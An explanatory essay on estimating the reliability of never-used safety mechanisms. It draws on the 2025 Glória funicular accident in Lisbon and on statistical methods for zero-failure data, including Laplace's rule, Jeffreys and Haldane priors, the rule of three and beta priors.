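# Estimating whether a safety mechanism that has never been used would work

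## What a never-used safety mechanism is, and what it means for one to work

A safety mechanism is a piece of equipment, a procedure or a standing promise meant to stop an emergency from becoming a disaster. Examples include emergency brakes, dam spillways, central banks' promises to lend in a panic, and safeguards against an unauthorised missile launch. Many of these sit idle for decades, and some have never been needed. People still stake lives and money on them, and most of those people don't run the mechanisms and can't test them. Anyone estimating the chance that one would work has to infer it from very little data.

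### The Glória funicular

On 3 September 2025, the cable joining the two cars of the Glória funicular in Lisbon failed. The brakeman of the upper car applied both of its brakes, but the car kept accelerating downhill, and 16 people died. Three days later, Portugal's air and rail accident investigation office, GPIAAF, published a description of how the funicular worked in its *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025).

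The two cars run on a street 276 metres long with an average gradient of 18 per cent. The cable passes underground from one car, round a large wheel at the top of the street, and down to the other, so the cars counterbalance each other. An empty car weighs about 14 tonnes, but the motors have to overcome only friction and the difference in passenger weight. The main brake uses compressed air to press eight shoes on each car against steel profiles lining the cable slot. A separate hand brake presses a block against each wheel.

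The designers had planned for a cable failure. A device on each car was meant to apply the air brake at full force when the cable went slack. A sensor at the upper wheel was also meant to cut the electricity, and the power loss was meant to apply the air brake too.

A rough calculation from GPIAAF's figures shows why this was not enough. On an 18 per cent slope, an empty 14-tonne car pulls downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 2.5 tonnes. While the cable holds, the other car cancels that pull, leaving only the pull from the difference in passenger weight. With 42 people in one car (its capacity), none in the other and 70 kilograms a person, that is about half a tonne. Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers*, which summarises the investigators' October 2025 preliminary report, says the cars held 27 and 33 people on the fatal trip, which makes the imbalance about 75 kilograms.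 So in ordinary service the brakes had to resist at most about a fifth of the pull of a single empty car. The calculation leaves out friction and momentum, but it agrees with GPIAAF's conclusion that the brakes could not stop moving cars unless the cable was balancing their empty weights, and therefore gave no redundancy if the cable failed.

Accounts differ on whether the air brake came on. According to GPIAAF, the sensor at the top cut the power as it should, which should have applied the brake, and the brakeman quickly applied it himself. GPIAAF had not yet checked the device on the car. Particle News' *lisbon funicular crash probe flags uncertified cable and maintenance failures*, an aggregator's digest of the preliminary report, says the power cut stopped the air brake from working, leaving only the hand brake. GPIAAF's description of the design is the better source, although it dates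 from the third day and GPIAAF warned readers not to draw conclusions about causes from it. If GPIAAF is right about the brake's capacity, the dispute makes little difference, because the air brake would not have held the car even if fully applied.

Inspections had been frequent. The maintenance plan ranged from daily visual checks to a major overhaul every four years, and the daily check on the morning of the accident found nothing wrong with the cable or the brakes. But the cable, 337 days into a planned life of 600, gave way inside its attachment to the upper car, where nobody can see it without taking the attachment apart. And no visual check could have shown that the brakes were too weak, because a brake in perfect condition looks the same whether or not it is strong enough.

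By October GPIAAF's investigators had established that the cable did not meet the specifications of Carris, the municipal company that runs the funicular, that it was not certified for carrying passengers, and that it was unsuitable for use with swivels, which the Glória had. The BBC reported in *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings* that nobody tested it before installation. Identical cables had run without incident for 601 days on the Glória and 606 on the Lavra, another Lisbon funicular, so GPIAAF concluded that other factors must have played a part.

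The only evidence on whether anyone had ever tested the brakes without the counterweight is second-hand. Portugal Resident relays a remark in the newspaper *Correio da Manhã* that nobody seemed able to remember a test of the emergency brake. This is not a finding of the investigators, who listed the working and effectiveness of the brakes among the things they still had to examine. After the accident, according to Particle News, the city's other funiculars had to stay shut until inspectors confirmed that their brakes could hold a car after a cable break. The German broadcaster DW reported that this confirmation was still outstanding.

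GPIAAF formally issued six safety recommendations on 11 November 2025, four to Carris and two to the transport regulator, the IMT. It asked Carris to revise its controls on buying, accepting and fitting safety-critical parts, and to review critically how it manages safety on its electric vehicles, including the funiculars. RTP's *GPIAAF formalizou recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT* (2026) reported in August that both bodies had accepted the recommendations. By December, according to Executive Digest's *Carris abriu Funicular da Graça 50 dias antes de concluir auditoria* (2026), safety recommendations remained unfulfilled, and Carris had opened a different funicular, the Graça, 50 days before finishing the internal audit of its maintenance plan.

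Carris had also hired an engineering centre, CATIM, to audit the Glória and three other historic lifts. CATIM's engineers wrote their reports in October and November 2025, but the contents became public only a year later. RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports that all four lifts had cables that were not certified for passengers. CATIM found no evidence that anyone had tested the Glória's last cable magnetically for internal damage after its installation in 2024. It judged that the Lavra, which had run until the day of the accident, did not meet the conditions for safe operation. On the Bica funicular, somebody had painted over corrosion. The Santa Justa lift also had the wrong type of cable, yet CATIM considered it safe. The Portugal Brief's *Audits Signed a Year Ago* (2026) reports that this was partly because the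 lift hangs on 12 cables. The fault mattered far less there because other cables could carry the load if one failed.

GPIAAF has not yet published its final report, which could still change the account of what the brakes did on the day. Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026) reports that GPIAAF had planned to finish in September 2026 but now expects to publish by the end of March 2027 because the technical examinations are complex.

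### Demands, failures and what a quiet record is worth

Engineers call an occasion when a safety mechanism is needed a *demand*. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the mechanism fails on such an occasion, and its *reliability* is one minus that probability. A demand must be defined by the emergency, because a mechanism can have a long record of ordinary use and no record in the emergency. The Glória's cars made 53 trips on the day of the accident and used the same brakes for ordinary stops. None of those stops was a demand, because the cable was still carrying most of the load each time.

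A *hidden failure* is a fault in an idle mechanism that nobody notices until the mechanism is tested or needed. A typical example is rust in a valve that never opens. The Glória's brakes had a slightly different problem. They were too weak for the job from the moment the system took that form, so they could have failed without anything breaking or wearing out. Both kinds of problem affect an estimate of the chance of failure in the same way.

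Defenders of an idle mechanism often point out that it has never failed. How much is that worth? Suppose that a passenger considers two possibilities about an emergency brake. Either it is sound and fails in 1 demand out of 100, or it is inadequate and fails in 9 out of 10. She gives the first possibility a probability of 80 per cent. This is her *prior*, the probability she holds before the evidence comes in. Twenty years then go by with no demand and, naturally, no failure. To obtain her *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, she weights each possibility by how likely it made what she saw:

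posterior = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

Both possibilities made an absence of failures certain, so nothing moves. Had there been one real demand, and had the brake held, the sum would be

posterior = (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.975

A single success under real conditions raises her confidence from 80 to more than 97 per cent, while twenty years without a demand left it unchanged. More generally, a mechanism with probability of failure *p* works on all *n* independent demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 1 for any *p* when *n* is zero (the next section covers small values of *n* above zero).

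People often know that there has been no accident, but not whether a demand has occurred. If demands arrive at a steady average rate of λ a year and the mechanism fails each time with probability *p*, accidents arrive at the rate λ × *p*, and an accident-free history is evidence about that product. If a brake always fails, on a line where the cable breaks once in 200 years on average, the chance of a century without an accident is still e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. An accident-free century therefore mostly reflects how rarely the cable breaks, though it is slight evidence that the brake works, since a perfect brake would have made it certain.

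Two events are *independent* if learning that one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other. Only then does multiplying their probabilities give the chance that both happen. Two independent brakes that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together once in 10,000. Doing this calculation for the two brakes on each Glória car would have given a badly wrong answer, because even both brakes together could not stop a car without its counterweight.

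### Four steps between an emergency and a rescue

To say that a mechanism "works" is to run together four separate things. Someone or something must recognise the emergency. A person or a device must then trigger the mechanism. The mechanism must operate in time. And its effect must be sufficient for the emergency at hand. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(works) = P(recognised) × P(triggered) × P(operates in time) × P(sufficient)

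where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With 95 per cent at every step, the whole chain comes to only about 81 per cent. More importantly, the product can never exceed its smallest factor. If the first three steps each stand at 99 per cent and the last at 10 per cent, the mechanism works less than one time in ten, and no amount of further evidence about the first three will improve that much.

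The Glória was in roughly this position. The sensor at the upper wheel registered the loss of load and the brakeman reacted at once, so recognition did not fail, and according to GPIAAF, neither did triggering. Accounts conflict on whether the air brake operated. Time was short in any case, since the preliminary report puts the first collision about 20 seconds after the cars began to move. But the failure was in sufficiency, which a drill measuring how fast brakemen react would not have tested.

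The difficult step varies with the mechanism. Nobody has to recognise a flood or open anything for an ungated spillway to start flowing, because the water runs over the lip once it rises high enough. However, the channel and the ground below might not withstand the flow. A central bank can create the money for emergency lending in an afternoon, but its officials may not recognise the panic or agree to lend.

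Whether a mechanism is sufficient also depends on how severe the emergency is. A brake that holds an empty car on dry rails may not hold a full one, and it may slip on wet rails. A probability of failure on demand therefore means little without specifying which demands it covers. An operator who quotes a single figure has usually already chosen those demands, whether or not they explain the choice.

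### Why a record may be empty

The simplest reason a safety mechanism has never been used is that no emergency has occurred. A reservoir may never have risen to its spillway, or an elevator cable may never have broken. The lack of use is then evidence about how often emergencies happen, but not about whether the mechanism works.

But a mechanism can also go unused because it prevents the emergency. Depositors who trust that a central bank will lend to their bank have less reason to run, and if they don't run, their bank needs no loan. In 2012 the European Central Bank announced a programme for buying the bonds of euro-area governments in difficulty. Those governments' borrowing costs fell, and ten years later the European Central Bank had bought no bonds under the programme. The programme was arguably useful anyway, and the episode suggests that investors believed the purchases would happen.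 But it isn't evidence that the purchases would have gone smoothly or been large enough, because a bluff that everybody believed would also have gone unused.

The remaining possibility is that people needed the mechanism and nobody used it. In 2001 the European Union adopted a law for giving temporary protection to refugees arriving in very large numbers. Governments did not activate it in 2015, when more than a million people sought asylum in Europe, and first did so in 2022, for people fleeing Ukraine. Whether 2015 counts as a failure is debatable. If the law fitted the situation, the mechanism failed at the triggering step, but if the ordinary asylum rules were the right tool, there was no demand on it. A list of past uses would be blank for 2015 in either case, so it is a poor way to find cases where people lacked the will to use a mechanism.

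The three explanations affect the estimate differently. An absence of emergencies should not change it. Deterrence is evidence that the mechanism is credible, but little evidence of how well it would perform. A missed demand should lower the estimate, perhaps by a lot. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what happened while the mechanism went unused, and mostly the people who run it have that knowledge.

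### Outsiders

An *outsider* is anyone who must judge a mechanism without operating it or having full access to it. Passengers are outsiders to a funicular's brakes, and depositors are outsiders to their bank's access to emergency loans. A regulator is also an outsider, though it has legal powers to ask questions. So is a state that has to guess how well a rival guards its missiles against accidental launch. Outsiders usually lack the design documents, test results and fault log. They can rarely run their own tests, and they may never hear about an occasion when the mechanism was needed if no one was injured.

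In Lisbon even the public authorities lacked some of this information. GPIAAF found that the transport regulator did not supervise the Glória, and in the first days of its investigation it could not determine which public body, if any, was required to. Carris, on its own initiative, had an accredited inspector attend the major overhauls every four years. In September 2025 city councillors asked for the reports on accidents in October 2024 and May 2025, and for a letter that the workers' committee had sent the mayor in 2023, according to a city council document (Câmara Municipal de Lisboa, 2025). Opposition councillors received the CATIM audits on 18 November 2026, about a year after the engineers had signed them. The Left Bloc, an opposition party, alleges that Carris's board and the deputy mayor had told councillors in June that no such report existed. The Portugal Brief found no response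 from Carris or the mayor in the coverage it drew on. Executive Digest's *Tragédia da Glória* (2026) counted 25 inspection reports and seven certifications that were still unpublished two days after the handover.

Most of those papers concern the condition of the equipment. An outsider who obtained all of them might still have missed the main problem: the brakes were meant to work if the cable failed, but they depended on that same cable. GPIAAF's investigators, who had access to the wreck and the operator's staff, explained this in writing within three days.

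## What can be inferred from no uses and a few tests

A passenger who assumes that a brake is either sound or inadequate is simplifying. A real brake might fail once in 1,000 demands, or once in ten, or every time. Statisticians have several methods that let the chance of failure take any value and that need only a count of successes and failures. These methods matter most when there have been no failures, because the obvious estimate, failures divided by trials, is then zero. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a supporter of a gas pipeline called the safety of its joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there. An opponent answered that the risk could not be zero, only very small. An estimate of that risk depends on the number of joints and on what one assumes before counting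 them.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Let p be the probability that the mechanism fails on demand, and let r = 1 − p be its reliability. Suppose the mechanism has worked in s of n trials.

The derivation starts with a prior. Laplace treated every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. If the trials are independent once r is fixed, a given record of s successes and n − s failures has the probability

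r^s × (1 − r)^(n−s)

Each value of r then gets a weight in proportion to how likely it made the record, just as the passenger weighted her two possibilities. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of r under those weights:

P(next succeeds) = ∫ r^(s+1) (1 − r)^(n−s) dr / ∫ r^s (1 − r)^(n−s) dr

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. A standard result gives ∫ r^a (1 − r)^b dr = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, and putting it into the top and bottom of the fraction gives

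P(next succeeds) = [(s+1)! (n−s)! / (n+2)!] × [(n+1)! / (s! (n−s)!)] = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no trials, it gives 1/2, which is the average of the uniform prior it assumes. A 50 per cent estimate that an untested brake will work therefore comes entirely from that assumption.

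After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2). A single failure among the n trials doubles this to 2/(n + 2). Engineers still use this rule. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives a car by itself in motorway traffic jams. In the paper's simplified example, a sensor that misses no pedestrian in 1,000 encounters is assigned a 1/1,002 chance of missing the next one.

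The rule gives less reassurance about a long series of demands than about a single one. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) gives the chance that the next m trials all succeed, after n straight successes, as (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A brake that has passed ten tests therefore has an 11/12 chance of passing the eleventh but only an 11/21 chance, about 52 per cent, of passing all of the next ten.

### The Jeffreys estimate

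Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, with a density proportional to 1/√(r(1 − r)). It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle, so it makes mechanisms that nearly always work or nearly always fail more probable than those in between. Statisticians like it because Jeffreys' method gives equivalent answers whether reliability is measured as a probability or as odds. A uniform prior on the failure chance is no longer uniform when converted to odds.

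The same derivation with this prior gives

P(next succeeds) = (s + 1/2) / (n + 1)

The Jeffreys prior is equivalent to having already seen half a success and half a failure. With no trials, it also gives an estimate of 1/2, which comes entirely from the prior. After ten passes and no failures, the chance of failure on the next trial is 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent, compared with 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, under the uniform prior.

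### The rule of three

A regulator may want to know how bad a mechanism could be and still have passed its tests. The usual practice is to find the value of p at which the chance of passing all n independent tests, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure chance p above which n independent tests would all succeed less than one time in 20. At the bound, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*.

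For ten passes, the exact bound is 26 per cent. The shortcut gives 30 per cent, which is a little high, so it is best kept for 30 or more tests. After one pass the exact bound is 95 per cent, and with no tests it is 100 per cent, because no result has ruled out a mechanism that always fails.

The 95 per cent describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many uses, not the probability that this brake's failure chance is below 26 per cent. Calculating that probability requires a prior. With the uniform prior, the corresponding bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or 24 per cent after ten passes, so the two bounds are close here.

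The 8.3 and 4.5 per cent figures estimate the chance that the eleventh trial fails, averaged over the failure chances the brake might have. The 26 per cent is compatible with both because it is an upper bound, the highest failure chance that the ten passes leave reasonably open. A passenger deciding whether to ride once needs the average, but an authority that will license the same design on fifty hillsides has good reason to look at the upper bound, because a bad design would be bad on all of them.

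### How many tests a claim needs

Turning the formula round gives the number of tests, all without failure, that someone needs before claiming with 95 per cent confidence that the failure chance is below a chosen level:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Failure chance to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Rule of three | Time at one test a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 5 years |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 25 years |
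| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 250 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 2,500 years |

Showing that a mechanism is ten times as reliable takes ten times as many tests. Even the number of tests in the third row is feasible for a valve that a technician can cycle in a minute, but the number in the first row isn't feasible for a spillway or an emergency loan.

Requiring a record with no failures can also reject good mechanisms. A mechanism with a failure chance of 0.5 per cent, half the limit in the second row, would get through 299 tests without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. Testers can allow for a failure if they run more tests. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, calculate with a uniform prior that ruling out a 5 per cent failure chance takes 92 tests if one fails and 123 if two do.

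Nuclear engineers also use the figure of 59. They run a computer model of a reactor 59 times with varying inputs and take the highest result as an upper limit for 95 per cent of possible outcomes, with 95 per cent confidence. Pál and Makai tested the method on simulated numbers, drawing one batch of 58, which gives just under 95 per cent confidence, and then 1,000 more batches of the same size. In 224 of the new batches, the highest value exceeded the highest in the first batch. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which is weaker than people tend to think. A mechanism that has passed 59 tests may still fail in nearly one demand out of 20.

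Engineers can run fewer tests if they know how a mechanism is built. In the BMW example, the car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian, and the sensors have missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians out of 1,000. Werling and colleagues combine these results to estimate that the whole system has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of failing. Testing only the whole system would have taken about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same figure. The estimate assumes that the sensors fail independently, and 1,000 encounters are far too few to check that assumption for failures this rare.

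### How to divide the outcomes

The rule of succession counts two outcomes, success and failure, but an emergency brake can fail at any of the four steps between an emergency and a rescue. We could instead treat success and the four kinds of failure as five equally likely outcomes. Zabell sets out the version of the rule for k outcomes, in which the chance of success after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + k). With five outcomes, the chance of success before any trial is 1/5. After ten passes, the chance of failure is 4/15, or 27 per cent.

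Another analyst might apply the two-outcome rule to each of the four steps separately and multiply the results. Her estimate of the mechanism's reliability would start at 1/16. After ten complete passes, it would be (11/12)^4, or 71 per cent, leaving a 29 per cent chance of failure. So three analysts who can each say that they assumed nothing in particular would get failure chances of 8.3, 27 and 29 per cent from the same ten tests.

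Keynes (1921) generalized this in *A Treatise on Probability*. If two unconnected characteristics are each equally likely to have any frequency, the frequency with which they occur together can't also be equally likely to take any value. He also noted that if an event fails to occur in a single trial, the two-outcome rule still gives it a chance of 1/3. Four or more incompatible events could all be in that position, and their chances would add up to more than one.

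One reply is that the question determines how to divide the outcomes. A passenger cares only whether the car stops, so she should count two. This settles how many outcomes to count, but it doesn't explain why she should start by giving each a probability of 1/2. Zabell concludes that alternatives are equally probable only when somebody judges them to be so. That seems right. The arithmetic can still be used, but it is no longer neutral, because its starting point is a judgement that the analyst has to defend.

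### Whether the trials are alike

Counting trials makes sense only if they resemble one another and the emergency the mechanism is meant for. Keynes insisted on both conditions and complained that a bare frequency cannot show whether either holds. At the rate they ran on the day of the accident, the Glória's cars would make about 19,000 trips a year. Someone who counted a year of ordinary stops as successes would put the brakes' chance of failure at about 1 in 19,000, although the number of relevant trials was zero. Tests that leave out the hard part of an emergency have the same problem to a lesser degree.

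"Alike" is best defined as *exchangeable*, a concept that Johnson introduced in the 1920s and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made central in the 1930s. Trials are exchangeable for someone if she thinks the order of the results carries no information, so that every sequence with the same number of successes is equally probable. Zabell considers this a great advance because it replaces vague claims about the uniformity of nature with a condition that people can check against their own beliefs. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of trials exchangeable must reason as if each trial had the same unknown chance of success, with some prior, not necessarily uniform, over that chance.

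The condition often fails for old machinery. For a rusting valve, nine passes followed by a failure are much worse news than a failure followed by nine passes. A simple count leaves out this order, which is the most useful part of the record.

Exchangeability also answers a smaller objection from Keynes. He complained that the proof multiplies the chances of successive trials as if they were independent, even though the rule implies that each success makes the next more likely. The trials are independent once r is known, but while it is unknown, each success is evidence that r is higher. Keynes calculated that the rule gives two successes in a row a prior chance of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The integral of r² from 0 to 1 is also 1/3, so the proof is consistent on this point.

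Dependence between tests is a more practical worry. Ten brake tests in one afternoon, with the same weather, crew and load, may provide little more evidence than one. Keynes argued that repeating a result under varied conditions strengthens an induction much more than adding similar cases. Ten tests in rain, frost and heat, with full cars and empty ones, would be far better evidence, even though n would still be 10 in the formula.

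Dependence between tasks can also reduce the number of tests needed. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, studies systems that must perform several types of task and assumes that success at one type is no evidence about another. If the tasks share components, however, a pass on one is evidence about the rest. A record without failures cannot show whether the tasks are linked in this way, so that has to be known from the design.

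### Why ignorance is not a uniform distribution

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1902 English translation; original 1814) took recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to one. The rule was for a person who knows only how many times the sun has risen. Critics have mocked the figure ever since, usually without mentioning Laplace's next sentence, which says the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs days and seasons.

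Laplace's rule of succession assumes that we know nothing about a mechanism except the results of its trials, which is rarely true of a safety mechanism. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan treated the rule's probabilities as minimum values that other knowledge could raise. That is reasonable for sunrises, but other knowledge about brakes can just as well lower the figure. An engineer who had spotted the flaw in the Glória funicular's design would have put the probability of its brakes working close to zero, whereas the rule gives 1/2 when there have been no trials.

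Keynes attacked the uniform prior itself. The statistician Karl Pearson had defended it from experience, arguing that the ratios statisticians meet show no tendency to gather around any particular value. Keynes replied that they gather near zero and one. He gave the examples of the share of a population that has red hair and the share called Jones. Nobody would think either share as likely to be above half as below it. The success rates of engineering designs also seem to gather near zero and one. A brake either has enough force for the load or it hasn't, so one that holds on exactly half of all demands would be unusual.

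The uniform prior also makes good mechanisms much less probable than it appears to. Before anyone has run a test, it gives a 99 per cent probability that the failure chance is above 1 per cent, and zero probability that the mechanism never fails. Zabell points out that the zero is an assumption of certainty, though it looks neutral, because no number of successes can then raise the probability that the mechanism is perfect.

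In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane offered a remedy, which is to give some probability from the start to the hypothesis that the mechanism never fails. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2024) traces the history of this idea. Suppose the hypothesis gets a probability of one half, and the other half is spread uniformly over all possible failure chances. After n passes and no failures, the probability that the mechanism is imperfect falls to 1/(n + 2). An imperfect mechanism would fail the next time with probability 1/(n + 2) as well, so the overall chance of failure is 1/(n + 2)². After ten passes this is 1 in 144, or 0.7 per cent.

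As tests accumulate without a failure, all of these estimates approach zero, but the relative differences between them do not disappear. The uniform estimate is 1.8 times the Jeffreys estimate after ten passes and almost exactly twice as large after 1,000, while the ratio of either to the Haldane-type estimate keeps growing. Rahrouh found that the number of failure-free tests needed to demonstrate a given reliability is very sensitive to the prior. For example, bringing the estimated chance of failure on the next trial down to 1 per cent takes 98 passes under the uniform prior, 49 under Jeffreys and 8 under the Haldane-type prior. A manufacturer who is free to pick the prior can therefore cut the number of tests required by more than nine-tenths.

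Breitung and Maes favour the uniform prior because, on average, its intervals are the shortest available and contain the true failure chance as often as they should. Their averages give every possible failure chance equal weight. The uniform prior does the same, so it is almost certain to do best on these measures, and the result will not persuade anyone who doubts that weighting.

Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, think the uniform prior is too pessimistic for rare failures because it pulls every estimate towards 1/2. They propose an estimator that minimises the worst-case value of a particular measure of error. With no failures in n tests, it gives about 1/(2.5n), and its exact value for ten passes is 3.4 per cent. Their measure penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, which suits an analyst who wants accuracy but perhaps not a passenger,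 for whom an underestimate is more dangerous. They also object, more convincingly, to analysts who use one formula when there has been a failure and another when there has been none. For the estimate to be credible, the analyst should choose the method before seeing the results.

If comparable systems have a record, an analyst can base the prior on it and does not need to argue about which prior represents ignorance. Without such a record, it is more honest to calculate the answer under several priors and show how much the results differ.

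### Coolen's lower and upper probabilities

Another option is to avoid using a single prior. *On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures* (Coolen, 2006) replaces the single estimate with a lower and an upper one, and the gap between them reflects how much uncertainty the data leave. The paper deals with failure rates over time, but the reasoning is easier to follow with tests that a mechanism passes or fails.

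Suppose that each trial puts some load on a brake, and that the brake holds whenever the load is below its strength, which is fixed but unknown. The brake has held in n trials. If the next load is exchangeable with the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking from lightest to heaviest. In n of those places, at least one earlier load was heavier, so the brake will hold again. In the remaining place the new load is the heaviest yet, and the record gives no information about what will happen. The brake might fail every time in that case, or never. The chance of failure therefore lies between

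0 and 1/(n + 1)

After ten passes, the range for the probability of failure is 0 to 9.1 per cent. The uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane-type estimates all fall inside it, as does Quigley and Revie's. The lower figure stays at zero however many tests the brake passes, because a brake that never fails would also pass them all. Coolen therefore focuses on the upper figure.

The same argument covers several future demands. The heaviest of all n + m loads falls among the m future ones with probability m/(n + m), so the upper probability of at least one failure is also m/(n + m). For ten passes and ten future demands, this is 50 per cent. A constant failure chance of 6.7 per cent per demand would produce the same result, and this chance is lower than the 9.1 per cent for one demand. Coolen found that the upper estimate of a failure rate likewise varies with the length of the future period, as well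 as with the length of the failure-free past, and therefore suggests predicting failures over the period of interest directly, without first estimating a rate.

This method still requires exchangeability, and applying it to the Glória's ordinary stops would have been as wrong as applying Laplace's rule to them. Its advantage is clearest when there are no trials. With n = 0 the ranking has only one place, so the method gives only a range of 0 to 1 for the chance of failure. Readers might mistake Laplace's 1/2 for a measurement, but they would not mistake this range for one. The range doesn't help a passenger decide whether to board, and she would need evidence from outside the mechanism's own record.

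## Choosing the starting probability

A brake that has passed ten tests may have an estimated failure chance of 8.3 per cent or 0.7 per cent, depending on whether the analyst started from a uniform prior or a Haldane-type one. Before the first test, the estimate is the average of the prior, so anyone who quotes a failure chance for a never-used mechanism has to explain where the prior came from. It usually comes from the record of comparable mechanisms. An assessor who has no such record, or doesn't trust it, can state the few things she can defend and assume the worst about the rest.

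### The reference class problem

Every mechanism belongs to many groups, and the groups have different records. The Glória's brakes were funicular brakes, but they were also brakes on a historic vehicle, brakes that staff checked every day, and brakes that could hold a car only with the help of a counterweight. An analyst would have been fairly confident in them based on the record of frequently inspected brakes, but not based on the record of brakes that depend on a counterweight.

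Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The logician John Venn illustrated it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, with an invented case. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, so an English person with tuberculosis could conclude either that Madeira would probably harm them or that it would probably help them.

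The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but narrowing a class makes its members more like the mechanism while leaving fewer of them to count. The narrowest class contains only the mechanism itself, which has never been used. Reichenbach's advice also doesn't help Venn's patient if nobody has collected figures on English people with tuberculosis.

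Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief still face the problem of choosing a reference class. Their probabilities are no guide to action if they may believe whatever they like, and they have to pick a class if their beliefs must match observed frequencies.

Engineers usually estimate a new system's chance of failure by selecting a population of similar systems and using its average, according to Strigini and Wright (2014) in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*. But the new system's own chance of failure may lie anywhere in the population's range, or outside it. Their examples of complex systems that failed on first operational use include the early Space Shuttle, the control system at Altona railway station and the Ariane 5 rocket. They put Ariane 5's chance of failure on that mission at 1, because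 the fault was in the design. Even so, they reject assuming the worst about every new system, because this would rule out many that are probably quite reliable.

### Fitting a beta prior to comparable systems

Once the analyst has chosen a class, she needs to turn its record into a prior. The usual tool is the *beta distribution*, whose density at a failure chance p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

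The uniform prior has a = b = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2. The average failure chance is a/(a + b), and after f failures in n trials it becomes

(a + f) / (a + b + n)

The parameter *a* acts like a count of earlier failures, and *b* like a count of earlier successes. Their sum is the weight of the prior, measured in trials.

Suppose 30 comparable mechanisms have each faced two real demands. Twenty worked both times, eight failed once and two failed both times, which makes 12 failures in 60 demands. A beta prior with parameters a and b has mean a/(a + b), which should equal the observed failure rate of 0.2. Under this prior, a mechanism fails both times with probability a(a + 1)/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)], which should equal 2/30. Solving the two equations gives a = 1 and b = 4. A new mechanism from this class therefore starts with a 20 per cent chance of failure, which falls to 1/15,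 or 6.7 per cent, if it passes ten realistic tests.

Another analyst might treat all 60 demands as trials of a single mechanism and add them to a Jeffreys prior, which gives a = 12.5 and b = 48.5. Her starting estimate would be almost the same, at 20.5 per cent, but ten passes would lower it only to 17.6 per cent. She assumes that every mechanism in the class has the same failure chance, so ten more passes add little to the 60 demands she has already counted. The first analyst allows the mechanisms to differ, and takes the ten passes as evidence that this is one of the more reliable ones.

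The record doesn't settle which of them is right. If all 30 mechanisms had a 20 per cent chance of failing on each demand, two or more would fail twice about a third of the time. If each had faced only one demand, the record would contain no information about how much they differ, because all priors with the same average give any set of single results the same probability. Records of first uses often contain only one result per mechanism.

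The chance that a new mechanism works on a single demand depends only on the average failure probability for its class, but its chance of getting through a series of demands also depends heavily on the spread. If every mechanism in the class fails 20 per cent of the time, a new one has an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten demands. Under the fitted beta prior, the chance is 29 per cent. If one mechanism in five always fails and the others never do, it is 80 per cent. Strigini and Wright prove that treating the average as if it were the true value always gives a pessimistic estimate of survival, so an analyst who knows only the average can use it and err on the safe side.

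### Rockets that have never flown

Rocket launches provide an unusually good public record of first uses. Although a rocket isn't a safety mechanism, its regulator has the same problem of assigning a failure probability to a vehicle that has never flown. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires companies seeking a launch licence to provide this probability as part of calculating the risk to people on the ground.

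The current rule is section 450.131 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR). For a vehicle or stage with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". For one with two or more flights, it must account for the vehicle's own flights in a statistically valid way. An older rule in nearly the same words, *14 C.F.R. § 417.224*, was due to lapse on 10 March 2026. Neither rule defines "similar", so the applicant and the FAA must decide which vehicles belong in the reference class.

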